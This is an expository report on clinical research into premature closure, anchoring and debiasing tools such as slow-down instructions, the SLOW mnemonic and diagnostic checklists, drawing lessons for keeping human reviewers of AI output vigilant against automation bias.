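# Lessons from clinical diagnostic debiasing for keeping human reviewers of AI vigilant

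## Premature closure in diagnosis and automation bias in review

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis, or any other answer, before checking the reasonable alternatives. Doctors often blame it when a diagnosis goes wrong, and for more than twenty years they have tried remedies: instructions to slow down, checklists, requirements to list alternatives, and written reflection on the evidence. Reviewers of AI run a similar risk. A reviewer here is a person who must accept, correct or reject what an AI system has produced or proposes to do. Reviewers start with a finished and usually correct answer, and may have to repeat the same check hundreds of times.

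*Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) describes a 61-year-old man who went to his primary care doctor after a month of burning pain and numbness in his left foot. The doctor found intact pulses, attributed the symptoms to peripheral neuropathy (damage to the nerves of the limbs) and referred him to podiatry. Over about two months the man returned to that doctor four times and went to urgent care twice. He never attended podiatry. The records of those visits contain no complete examination of the leg, and each visit ended with the same diagnosis and referral. By the time he reached the emergency department, his lower leg was dusky and had no palpable pulse. A scan showed a complete blockage of the main artery in the thigh. Surgeons bypassed the blockage, but infections followed and he lost the leg above the knee.

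Suppose the same doctor uses an AI note-taker, which listens to the visit and drafts the record. The draft mentions foot pain, known neuropathy and a referral to podiatry, but leaves out the patient's remark that his right foot felt fine. Everything in the draft is true, it reads like a competent note, and the doctor signs it. The missing remark mattered because neuropathy usually affects both feet, so pain in only one should have prompted someone to look for another cause.

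### The basic terms

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. For the man with the painful foot, it should have included arthritis, damage to a single nerve and a narrowed artery as well as neuropathy. Etchells places the first mistake at this stage, when arterial disease was left off the list even though about 15% of primary care patients with foot pain have it. This omission is an example of premature closure. Anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first impression as new information comes in, better explains the six visits that followed, when the pain was getting worse but the diagnosis didn't change.

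Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. It resembles premature closure, except that the first impression comes from the machine. Merck Manuals' *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* describes a similar problem among clinicians, a variation of premature closure in which a later clinician accepts a colleague's working diagnosis without independently collecting and reviewing the data. Electronic records can make this worse, since a diagnosis first entered as probable gets copied from note to note until it looks settled.

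Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, describes one such diagnosis. Doctors treated a 44-year-old man for inflammation of the blood vessels in the brain. The diagnosis was provisional, but they came to think of it as certain and recorded it that way in his chart. Repeated scans showed his lesions growing. Four months after he first came in, a second biopsy showed a brain tumour.

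A colleague's opinion can sway a doctor's judgment even when the doctor has the whole case to hand. Etchells cites a randomised trial in which physicians read a scenario about chest pain. They were 10% more likely to list coronary heart disease as their first impression if the scenario mentioned that another doctor suspected it. People respond similarly to AI, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on decades of automation research. They agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also take a fluent style or citations as a sign that the content is accurate.

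A reviewer can miss a real error by passing it, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a sound output. Someone who approves everything raises no false alarms and misses every error, but will still be right most of the time if errors are rare. Separate experiments examine how rarity itself raises the miss rate. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt through repeated exposure. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar effect, approval fatigue, among people who use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps and ask permission along the way. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

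### How common diagnostic error is

Estimates of diagnostic error depend a good deal on who counts and how. Etchells gives roughly 20 errors per 1,000 primary care visits. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the published range as 5% to 13% of outpatients and 5% to 23% of inpatients.

Their own study covered general medical patients admitted to five Swiss hospitals in 2022. Two internists read the records of 347 randomly selected patients, each in chronological order to limit hindsight bias. They found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients, or 15%. Of those, 43 came to some harm and five to major harm, defined as death, permanent disability or a life-threatening event.

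An American study of medical inpatients that used similar methods found a rate of 7%. Marx and colleagues suggest that their broader definition explains part of the gap, because they also counted missed opportunities in patients who never received a final diagnosis. The counting also involves a lot of judgment. Working separately, the two internists agreed on an error in only 18 patients. They disagreed or were unsure about dozens more, and most of the errors in the final count came from discussing those cases. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, note that the field still has no single accepted definition of diagnostic error, which makes rates hard to compare across studies. The 15% is probably best treated as a rough estimate.

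The share of these errors due to premature closure is even less certain. Newman-Toker calls it one of the most common causes but gives no percentage. The Swiss study comes closest to a count. In it, doctors failed to consider the correct diagnosis, or considered it late, in 40 of 52 patients (77%), and gave too much weight to a competing diagnosis in 26 (50%). One patient had a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The team diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and when the patient deteriorated overnight they suspected a clot in the lungs. The next morning surgeons operated for necrotising fasciitis, a fast-moving infection that destroys tissue. Few of these errors had a single cause, though. They involved between six and seven contributing factors on average, and in 60% of the patients someone failed to order a needed test or ordered it late.

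### Two explanations of diagnostic error

Failing to consider the correct diagnosis is a description of what happened, and it fits two quite different accounts of why.

Both accounts use the dual-process theory of thinking. *Primer 3*, a 2025 teaching text on clinical reasoning from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the usual version. Type 1 thinking is fast and automatic, as when a doctor recognises a familiar condition from the doorway. A doctor who writes out the findings for and against each possible diagnosis is using Type 2 thinking, which is slow and effortful.

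On the first account, diagnostic error happens when fast thinking produces a wrong answer and slow thinking doesn't correct it. The doctor has the knowledge needed but doesn't use it. The best-known advocate of this view is the emergency physician Pat Croskerry. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), he argued that cognitive errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments and that doctors can largely prevent them through metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking. A doctor who knows how reasoning tends to fail can build in a required step meant to interrupt quick judgment and make them think again. This report calls such a step a cognitive forcing tool, and in medicine the idea began with Croskerry's proposal.

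Croskerry described forcing strategies at three levels: universal, generic and specific. The specific ones are tied to known pitfalls in clinical reasoning. Newman-Toker, who draws on this work, shows how general and specific strategies might be combined. Doctors learn about the main biases, including premature closure, so that they can notice when they are at risk. They also learn concrete warning signs, such as a patient who fails to respond to treatment or keeps coming back with the same complaint. The man with the painful foot had come back several times. Croskerry proposed teaching the method to both trainees and practising doctors, to "inoculate" them against error.

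On the other account, the doctor either lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to recall it at the right moment. Its chief defenders are Geoffrey Norman and colleagues, who study medical expertise. They argue that fast thinking is often correct, that slow thinking is often wrong, and that good diagnosticians differ from poor ones mostly in what they know and how well they have organised it. Marx and colleagues, citing Norman's recent work, report emerging evidence that the organisation of knowledge strongly influences diagnostic accuracy.

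The two accounts imply different remedies for the doctor with the foot patient. If he knew that neuropathy tends to be symmetrical and that arterial disease is common in patients with foot pain, a well-timed "What else could it be?", as Etchells recommends, might have been enough. If neither fact was available to him, he could have paused for ten minutes and reached the same diagnosis with more confidence. He would have needed the facts themselves, for instance from a structured assessment of leg pain that includes the blood vessels, which Etchells also recommends.

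The retrospective evidence seems at first to favour Croskerry. Etchells reports that about 75% of diagnostic errors have a cognitive component, based on an analysis of 583 errors that physicians reported themselves. This figure is weak evidence, because missing knowledge can count as cognitive too. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* cites more direct evidence from an investigation of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals. The investigators attributed only about 3% of the errors to gaps in knowledge and nearly all the rest to flaws in reasoning, such as overrating the usefulness of a finding.

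The 3% figure seems open to a serious objection. The investigators work backwards from a known mistake, and the same paper points to research showing how hard it is to identify biases in retrospect. A chart may show that a doctor overrated a finding, but it will rarely show whether he did so in haste or because he had never learned how weak the finding was as evidence. Knowledge gaps are therefore easy to undercount.

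Recent reviews have moved towards attributing diagnostic errors to both bias and gaps in knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the two contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree, and that interventions aimed only at bias have brought inconsistent benefit. The older view persists in teaching, and *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* still attributes diagnostic errors largely to bias rather than to deficits in medical knowledge. If bias were a sufficient explanation, telling doctors to slow down should reduce errors, but the results in trials have mostly been disappointing.

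The same division applies to reviewers of AI. A doctor who was at the consultation knows what the patient said, so a prompt to think again could remind them of a remark the AI left out. But an administrator who approves an AI summary of a brain scan may be unable to recognise the error, even with more time to think.

### Why institutions rely on human reviewers

Human review catches many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI note-takers, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, a figure that leaves out any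 errors they missed.

AI agents add another reason. Mitchell and colleagues point out that they can take costly or irreversible actions, and that developers cannot list every possible sequence of actions in advance, let alone test them all. Somebody therefore has to judge the system's behaviour while it runs. Companies and regulators have largely given that job to the user, but Mitchell and colleagues object that an overseer's presence does not make the oversight reliable.

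In the European Union, human oversight is also becoming a legal duty. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in education, asylum and criminal justice, as well as AI in some regulated products. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to keep in mind that they may come to trust the output automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

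These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside regulated products. The EU postponed the duties to these dates in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals cite delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need in order to comply.

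Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the provider has the duty to enable awareness of it. Yet the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload and the working environment. They see a considerable risk that providers will simply tell overseers that the bias exists. They prefer to read Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce the bias, but warn that overcorrecting leads people to reject sound output.

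A notice alone would be a weaker version of what Croskerry proposed for doctors, because it would warn reviewers about bias without forcing them to take a second look. It would also depend on suspicious reviewers knowing enough to find the fault.

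## Telling doctors to slow down

The advice to slow down follows from Croskerry's account of error. It assumes that a hurried doctor who is told to take more time will use it for slow thinking, that slow thinking will expose the flaw in the first answer, and that the doctor will replace that answer with a better one.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives much the same advice for decisions in general. Monteiro's (2013) doctoral thesis, *The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy*, supervised by Geoffrey Norman, quotes Kahneman's instruction to "recognize that you are in a conceptual minefield, slow down" and call on slow thinking for help. But a doctor can fail at any of these steps, for example by slowing down without thinking any differently, or by thinking hard and still not finding the flaw.

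### Instructions to be quick or thorough

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 internal medicine cases on a computer to 204 second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools. They told the 96 residents who took part in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The thorough group spent 89 seconds on each case and the quick group 69, so the instruction did slow people down. The thorough group got 45.0% of the diagnoses right and the quick group 44.5%. The groups were not randomized, so the comparison could have hidden a benefit if the 2011 residents were weaker diagnosticians to begin with.

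In a follow-up experiment, *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to quick or slow instructions for 20 written cases. The quick group had to imagine a busy emergency department with a backlog of patients. They had about 30 minutes for all the cases and could see a timer. The slow group had 45 minutes and was told to consider all the data before reaching a diagnosis. The quick group averaged 55 seconds per case and the slow group 73. The residents scored 43% under both sets of instructions, and the physicians scored 70% when quick and 71% when slow. Monteiro calculated that the experiment could have detected a difference of four percentage points. Experience mattered far more than instructions, since the physicians were faster than the residents and much more accurate.

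The same experiment tested interruptions, which some emergency physicians suspected made doctors take shortcuts. In half the cases, a simulated page gave the doctors a phone extension to remember, and then a multiple-choice question blocked the screen until they answered it correctly. The interruptions added about eight seconds to each case but had no effect on accuracy. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports three more experiments that also found no loss of accuracy, even when residents couldn't go back to the part of the case they had already read.

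Doctors in these experiments also tended to take longer on the cases they got wrong, by 17 seconds on average in the 2014 experiment. Slower doctors may simply be worse diagnosticians, so *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) compared each resident's correct diagnoses with the same resident's incorrect ones. Across 117 residents, correct diagnoses took 115 seconds and incorrect ones 129. Hard cases take longer and also produce more wrong answers, so this difference doesn't show that extra thought causes errors. But the results suggest that doctors already slow down on many of the cases they get wrong, without being told to.

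### When doctors have too little time

Rushing doctors can still make them less accurate. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2016), 42 senior residents in Saudi Arabia diagnosed eight written cases. After each case, the computer told 23 of them that they were behind schedule. Those residents spent 96 seconds per case and scored 0.33 out of 1. The other 19, who saw no such messages, spent 152 seconds per case and scored 0.51.

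*Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result from a larger experiment with 75 residents. Those under time pressure spent 86 seconds per case and scored 0.44, while the others spent 182 seconds and scored 0.53. The pressured residents also reported more stress and came up with fewer plausible alternative diagnoses. The researchers think these two effects explain the lost accuracy. However, only the links from time pressure to stress and to fewer alternatives were statistically significant, so the links from those effects to accuracy are less certain.

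Pressure may have hurt accuracy here and not in Canada because it was more severe. The Canadian instructions changed the time per case by only about 20 seconds, and even the quick groups were reminded not to sacrifice accuracy. The Saudi residents lost between one and one and a half minutes per case and were repeatedly told that they were late. Difficulty may matter too. In an analysis done after the 2016 results were in, Alqahtani and colleagues found that pressure reduced accuracy only when the cases were not too hard and the doctors had an intermediate level of expertise. Doctors probably need a certain amount of time to use what they know, and gain little from having more. If so, reducing a very heavy workload could help reviewers of AI more than asking them to take care at their usual pace.

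In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) varied both time pressure and the wording of the case. They asked 39 emergency physicians, most of them fully qualified, to each give three possible diagnoses. One case described a patient with a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. One version put the familiar clues at the start and in textbook language, such as "hemoptysis" for coughing up blood. The other scattered the same facts through the text in plainer words. Some participants had 62 seconds to read the case, with a countdown on the screen, and the rest had no time limit.

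The wording affected whether physicians listed pulmonary embolism at all. The time limit's effect on this was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), but the sample was too small to settle whether there was one. Among the 32 physicians who did list it, those with the time limit were much more likely to put it first, though the estimate is very imprecise. A second case, about a lung disease, could not be analysed because only 9% of participants identified the disease. The effect of wording is a problem for the advice to slow down, because a physician with unlimited time still has to read the case as someone else has written it, as does a reviewer who starts from an AI's summary.

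### Taking a second look

A doctor can answer quickly and then go back, instead of working slowly from the start. In an experiment in Monteiro's thesis, residents diagnosed 16 written cases. Those told to be quick took 97 seconds per case and scored 60%. A slower group took 111 seconds and scored 64%, a difference small enough to be chance. The 47 residents in the quick group could then review every case, with instructions to reconsider all the evidence before confirming or changing each diagnosis.

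They spent an average of 17 seconds on each review and changed 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%. Their average score rose from 60.5% to 61.5%. Half could reread the full case, while the others saw only the main complaint and a photograph. Those with the full case changed more diagnoses but didn't end up more accurate.

Part of the problem is that extra time doesn't give doctors more knowledge, and *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, describes slow thinking as applying knowledge. The results on experience fit this explanation. In the second-look experiment, senior residents scored 65% and junior residents 55%, a much bigger gap than the one between first and second answers. In the 2014 experiment, participants with higher scores on the national licensing examination also tended to be more accurate.

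The residents were also poor at choosing which cases to reconsider. They had some sense of where they had gone wrong, since the diagnoses they changed had originally averaged 0.64 points out of 2, compared with 1.25 for those they kept. Yet they changed only 28 of the 158 diagnoses that were completely wrong. Staal and colleagues found a similar weakness. Their residents were more confident when they were right, but a resident's average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy. The residents wanted to look something up in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, but the difference was not statistically significant.

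Errors due to bias may be especially hard to notice. Staal and colleagues tried to induce availability bias, the tendency to choose a diagnosis because a similar case comes easily to mind, by showing residents one disease and then a similar-looking case of another. The attempt failed overall, but in an exploratory analysis, the residents who wrongly gave the earlier diagnosis took 115 seconds, the same as those who got the case right. Other errors took 136 seconds. With so few biased answers this is only a hint, but if it holds up, doctors have no reason to pause when they make the biased errors that pausing should catch.

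A second look can also make a diagnosis worse. The residents in Monteiro's study changed six diagnoses that had been fully correct, and lost an average of 0.8 points on each. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* reports a trial of step-by-step reflection in which participants kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they were as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

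This matters more when most first answers are right. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who takes a second look at all of them might correct 10 of the errors (20%) but wrongly reject 19 of the sound outputs (only 2%). Whether the second look is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a wrongly rejected output.

### The SLOW mnemonic

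Perhaps a bare instruction is too vague, and doctors need to know what to do with the time. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, built a tool for this around the word SLOW, whose letters give four prompts:

- S: "Sure?", aimed at overconfidence and hindsight bias
- L: "Look / Lacking / Link", aimed at several biases
- O: "Opposite", aimed at anchoring
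- W: "Worst case scenario", aimed at the habit of ending a search once something turns up

A randomised online trial tested the SLOW tool with medical students and doctors of all grades from the UK, Ireland and North America. Participants worked through ten short cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. The SLOW group had a brief introduction to the tool and had to complete an on-screen checklist after every case before moving on. The control group solved the same cases without the tool. Both groups saw a clock counting upwards, intended to create a sense of urgency.

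More than half the participants were wrong on nine of the ten cases. Error rates ranged from 32% on the case about availability bias to 99% on one that tested whether participants took account of how common a condition is. The SLOW group averaged 2.8 correct answers out of ten and the control group 3.1. The groups did not differ significantly on any single case, and error rates did not differ detectably by seniority or age.

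The trial had serious problems. O'Sullivan and Schofield recruited 300 people, but most gave up after a case or two, and only 76 gave answers good enough to analyse, far fewer than the target of about 168. Even so, the confidence interval extends only to an improvement of about half a case in ten, so a large benefit looks unlikely for people who use the tool as these participants did. The main uncertainty is how they used it. The SLOW group took 1,472 seconds in total and the control group 1,359, a difference that could easily be chance. The tool may therefore not have slowed participants down at all, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through the prompts.

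The tool looked much better in the interviews. A separate group of 20 students and doctors at an Edinburgh teaching hospital talked through the cases aloud, the first quarter of them without the tool and the rest with it. They tended to settle on an interpretation at once. In a case of hidden infection, some immediately assumed the patient was seeking drugs, and that assumption influenced all their later reasoning. Experienced doctors made the same mistakes as students. People rarely changed their minds, but they did so slightly more often with SLOW. The prompts led many of them to reconsider the problem from the beginning, and thinking about the opposite led some to add precautions to their plans even when they kept a wrong first diagnosis.

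The users liked SLOW and felt that it made them more accurate and thoughtful, so a hospital that had asked only for their opinion would probably have adopted it. Some of the benefit they felt may be real, since SLOW could have led to safer plans, which a count of correct diagnoses would miss. But talking aloud is itself a way of slowing down, and the interviewer knew some of the participants personally. O'Sullivan and Schofield acknowledge that their own confirmation bias might tempt them to explain away the trial's result, and they conclude that the evidence does not support using the tool in routine practice. Their result is more convincing because, unlike Norman's group, they set out to show that countering bias would work.

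### Training in cognitive forcing strategies

The training Croskerry proposed goes further than a reminder. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) explain in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* that a doctor must know the common biases, detect when one is affecting their judgement, decide to intervene and then apply the right strategy, without becoming paralysed by indecision.

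An exploratory study, *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error*, gave such training to 56 senior medical students during an emergency medicine rotation. The training showed no benefit even when students were tested immediately afterwards, but the study was small and lacked an adequate control group. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues then ran a larger test with 191 final-year students, reported in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. In it, 145 students attended a 90-minute seminar modelled on Croskerry's approach, where they practised on cases and got feedback. The other 46 were given that time for private study.

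The seminar covered availability bias and search satisficing, a form of premature closure in which a doctor finds one problem and stops looking for a second. More than three weeks later, the students' end-of-rotation examination included six test cases. Two of these had a second diagnosis, such as a dislocated fingertip in an X-ray that also showed a broken bone in the hand. In these cases, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second diagnosis. In the cases designed to test availability bias, the correct answer was an uncommon condition that resembled a common one, and 45% of each group found it.

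Two further cases had only one diagnosis, to test whether training would make students search too much. It didn't, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others named a second problem that wasn't there. Students were at least as likely to report a second diagnosis when none existed as when one did. They could not tell the two situations apart, and a reminder to keep looking cannot teach them to.

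Sherbino and colleagues had only enough students to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. They also allocated students by rotation instead of at random, and a single seminar may be too little to change a habit. They suggest that students may already reason slowly because they lack experience, so experts might gain more from the training. There is little evidence on this question overall. BestBETs, which reviews evidence on clinical questions, found only two relevant studies among the 615 papers its search returned.

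Training did reduce errors in at least one randomised trial, described by Hartigan and colleagues. Mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them, in the context of diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, went on to make fewer errors in written cases designed to provoke those mistakes. The training may have worked because it dealt with a single diagnosis. By contrast, a workshop for family medicine residents, who applied the ideas to their own clinic patients, did not improve their ability to recognise when they were at risk of bias. Emergency physicians who attended another workshop reported that they had become better at spotting biases, but, as with SLOW, this was their own impression of the training.

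### What short written cases leave out

Defenders of pausing can reply that these experiments removed much of what makes a pause useful. A written case contains all the information the participant will ever get. During a planned time-out on a ward, a doctor could ask the patient another question, repeat an examination or order a test. Participants were also told to slow down on every case, whereas Hartigan and colleagues say the advice applies when something is unexpected or the risk is high. They also note that most of the studies took place in laboratory settings and enrolled students or residents.

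Monteiro defends the written cases by arguing that they clearly separated experienced physicians from residents, so they must measure something real about diagnostic skill. That is fair, but it doesn't address the point about new information. The defenders' reply also doesn't solve the problem of knowing when to pause, given how many wrong diagnoses the residents in the second-look experiment left unchanged.

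In an experiment described in PSNet's *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?* (2013), internal medicine residents examined a realistic heart simulator and then worked through a checklist of the main parts of a cardiac examination. Their accuracy improved only if they could examine the simulator again afterwards. Similarly, the doctor with the AI-drafted note about the painful foot may need to listen to a recording of the visit or ask the patient again, because rereading the draft would not recover his remark about his other foot.

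## Checklists and forced differential diagnosis

A doctor who slows down still has only their own memory to draw on. A checklist can add to it by listing things to consider that someone else has worked out in advance. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) proposed using checklists in diagnosis, partly because they had worked well elsewhere. Airline pilots began using them routinely after a Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its pilot had forgotten to release the elevator locks. More recently, an international project halved deaths from surgery after introducing a 19-item checklist for operating theatres.

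Ely and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with flying has limits. A crew reads its list aloud at a fixed moment before take-off, and anyone can see whether the locks are off. Diagnosis is mostly silent, solitary work that may stretch over months, with no natural point to stop and read a list. A completed thought is also harder to verify than a completed action. Reviewers of AI are better placed in one respect, because they usually accept or reject an output at a definite moment, but they can still tick "I considered alternatives" without having considered any.

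### Process checklists and content checklists

A process checklist is a list of general questions about one's own reasoning. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives "what else can it be?" as a typical item. Ely and colleagues' general checklist includes "Was I comprehensive?" and "What is the worst-case scenario?" The SLOW tool is also a process checklist. The same questions apply to every patient, so a hospital needs only one such list.

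A content checklist lists specific things to consider or inspect. Ely and colleagues' checklist for sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat, lists 29 causes or groups of causes, including anaemia, dehydration, an overactive thyroid and a clot in the lungs. Symbols mark the causes that doctors often miss and those that are dangerous to miss. Other content checklists list things to examine, such as the one for ankle injuries, which includes several physical tests and a warning about overlooked ruptures of the Achilles tendon.

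A card headed "leg pain" could have reminded the doctor to consider arterial disease in the man with the painful foot. But somebody has to write a separate card for each complaint. Ely used textbooks to write cards for 46 complaints, then revised them over two years in his own clinic. He and his colleagues wanted each card to cover at least 99% of the patients who came in with that complaint.

At that stage their evidence was anecdotal. A 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease came to the clinic short of breath, four days after a visit where doctors had blamed a flare-up of that disease. Treatment cleared her wheezing but not her breathlessness. Ely went through the card for breathlessness with the resident, which prompted a blood test and then a scan that showed clots in her lungs. Ely and colleagues also report that many other readings of the cards changed nothing, and that many led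 to further tests with negative results.

### A trial with real patients

Ely then tested the cards in a randomised trial at the University of Iowa between 2010 and 2013. Fourteen doctors, five in the emergency department and nine in a same-day clinic, saw a total of 100 patients. The trial randomised doctors instead of patients, because a doctor who had just read a card might remember it when seeing the next patient.

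Seven doctors worked as usual. The other seven took the history, examined the patient, stated their diagnosis, and then read the relevant card aloud, usually in front of the patient. The cards listed 22 possible diagnoses on average. A month later the investigators compared the recorded diagnosis with information from later records or a phone call to the patient. They counted a difference as an error if it would probably have changed the patient's treatment.

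Doctors with checklists had an average error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the others. The p-value was 0.46, meaning that if the checklists made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance nearly half the time. AHRQ lists the result as no significant difference.

The trial was a pilot, meant to refine the procedures and provide estimates for a larger study, and was too small to settle the question. Detecting a fall in errors from 20% to 10% would have required 230 patients in each group, but the groups had only 53 and 47. The investigators also couldn't reach ten patients and assumed that their diagnoses had been correct. Eight of those ten had seen usual-care doctors, so the assumption may have hidden some of that group's errors.

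The cards did broaden the doctors' thinking. Doctors with a checklist considered 6.5 diagnoses per patient, compared with 3.4 for the others. Part of that gap existed before anyone read a card. The checklist doctors already had 4.3 diagnoses in mind, perhaps because they knew they would be given one.

The extra possibilities led to a corrected diagnosis for only one of the 53 patients, though. This patient had swollen legs, which the doctor first put down to kidney failure. After reading the card, the doctor blamed two of the patient's medicines instead, and the swelling went away when the patient stopped taking them. No doctor gave up a correct diagnosis after reading a card, and only this one patient had an extra test because of a card.

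Reading a card took 80 seconds on average, so the group read for about 70 minutes to correct one diagnosis. That could be worthwhile when the alternative is a patient getting the wrong treatment. A reviewer who checks 300 AI outputs a day would need more than six and a half hours to read a card for each one.

Results were better in the emergency department, where doctors who used the checklist had an error rate of 19.1%, compared with 45.0% for the others (p = 0.04). But the investigators decided to split the data this way only after seeing them, and the split compared just three doctors with 27 patients against two doctors with 15. At least three of the emergency errors may not have been errors, because some emergency doctors record a symptom such as "abdominal pain" instead of a diagnosis, apparently for legal reasons, even when their treatment shows that they had a cause in mind.

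Reading the cards corrected only one diagnosis in the entire trial, so it cannot explain the gap of 26 percentage points in the emergency department. The emergency doctors with cards may have been better diagnosticians to begin with, or they may have thought harder because they expected to read a card in front of the patient. The gap could also be due to chance.

### Lists with and without the right answer

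The Iowa trial could not separate the effect of having to think of alternatives from the effect of seeing them in print. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that could. In it, 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, all played by the same actor on video. For each patient, students could choose from 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray or a recording of the heart sounds, and had to interpret the results themselves. They could stop at any time and type in a diagnosis.

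The researchers assigned the students at random. One group gave only a final diagnosis. Another did forced differential diagnosis alone, writing down every diagnosis they considered along the way and ranking them at the end. The remaining students had the same instruction plus a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for half their cases. The researchers made two versions of the list so that each disease was present for some students and missing for others. They also warned students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

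Kämmer and colleagues report these averages:

| Condition | Final diagnosis correct | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Time per case | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.49 | not applicable | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Told to list alternatives | 0.53 | 0.69 | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| List containing the right answer | 0.75 | 0.89 | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| List lacking the right answer | 0.43 | 0.66 | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

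A list that included the right answer raised students' accuracy by 26 percentage points over no aid (P < 0.001). Students who had to list alternatives did four points better than the unaided group, and students with an incomplete list did six points worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The bare instruction may have failed because it didn't get students to think of anything new. They listed 3.7 diagnoses per case, about as many as people in earlier studies listed unprompted. Kämmer and colleagues suggest that a better instruction might specify how many alternatives to find and how early, or explain how to test them. The cases were also fairly typical examples of each disease, so students had little reason to consider a wide range of diagnoses. The experiment is therefore evidence against simply telling people to list alternatives, but it leaves open whether a more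 demanding instruction would work.

### Confidence after an incomplete list

Both kinds of list made students more confident, by about ten points on the 10-to-100 scale after adjustment for the difficulty of the case and whether the answer was right. With an incomplete list, the rise in confidence was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy was not. Students given an incomplete list were therefore more confident than students with no aid, but no more accurate and possibly less so.

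Ely and colleagues warned in 2011 that checklists could give false reassurance. Someone reviewing AI output may work through a list and feel that they have checked the output thoroughly. If it contains a kind of error that isn't on the list, they may approve it with more confidence than if they had never seen the list.

Reviewers need to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Kämmer and colleagues measured this by subtracting each student's average confidence in wrong answers from their average confidence in right ones. The gap was 11 points with no aid, 17 when students were told to list alternatives, 10 with an incomplete list and 3 with a complete one. None of these differences was statistically significant, and six cases per student are too few to measure the gap well.

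A later experiment in Rotterdam had more hopeful results. First-year residents in general practice read nine electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), and a week later read the same nine with either a process or a content checklist. Their average confidence didn't change, but it matched their accuracy more closely. However, every resident had a checklist the second time, so the improvement might have come from practice alone.

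### How complete a list must be

The Berlin results allow a rough estimate of how often a list must contain the right answer to be worth using. Suppose it does so in a share *p* of cases. Using the raw averages, accuracy across all cases is then:

0.75*p* + 0.43(1 − *p*) = 0.43 + 0.32*p*

Students with no aid scored 0.49. The list leads to a higher score than that when *p*, the share of cases in which it contains the right answer, is greater than 0.06/0.32, or about 19%. Students who had to name alternatives scored 0.53, and the list leads to a higher score than theirs only when *p* is greater than 0.10/0.32, or about 31%.

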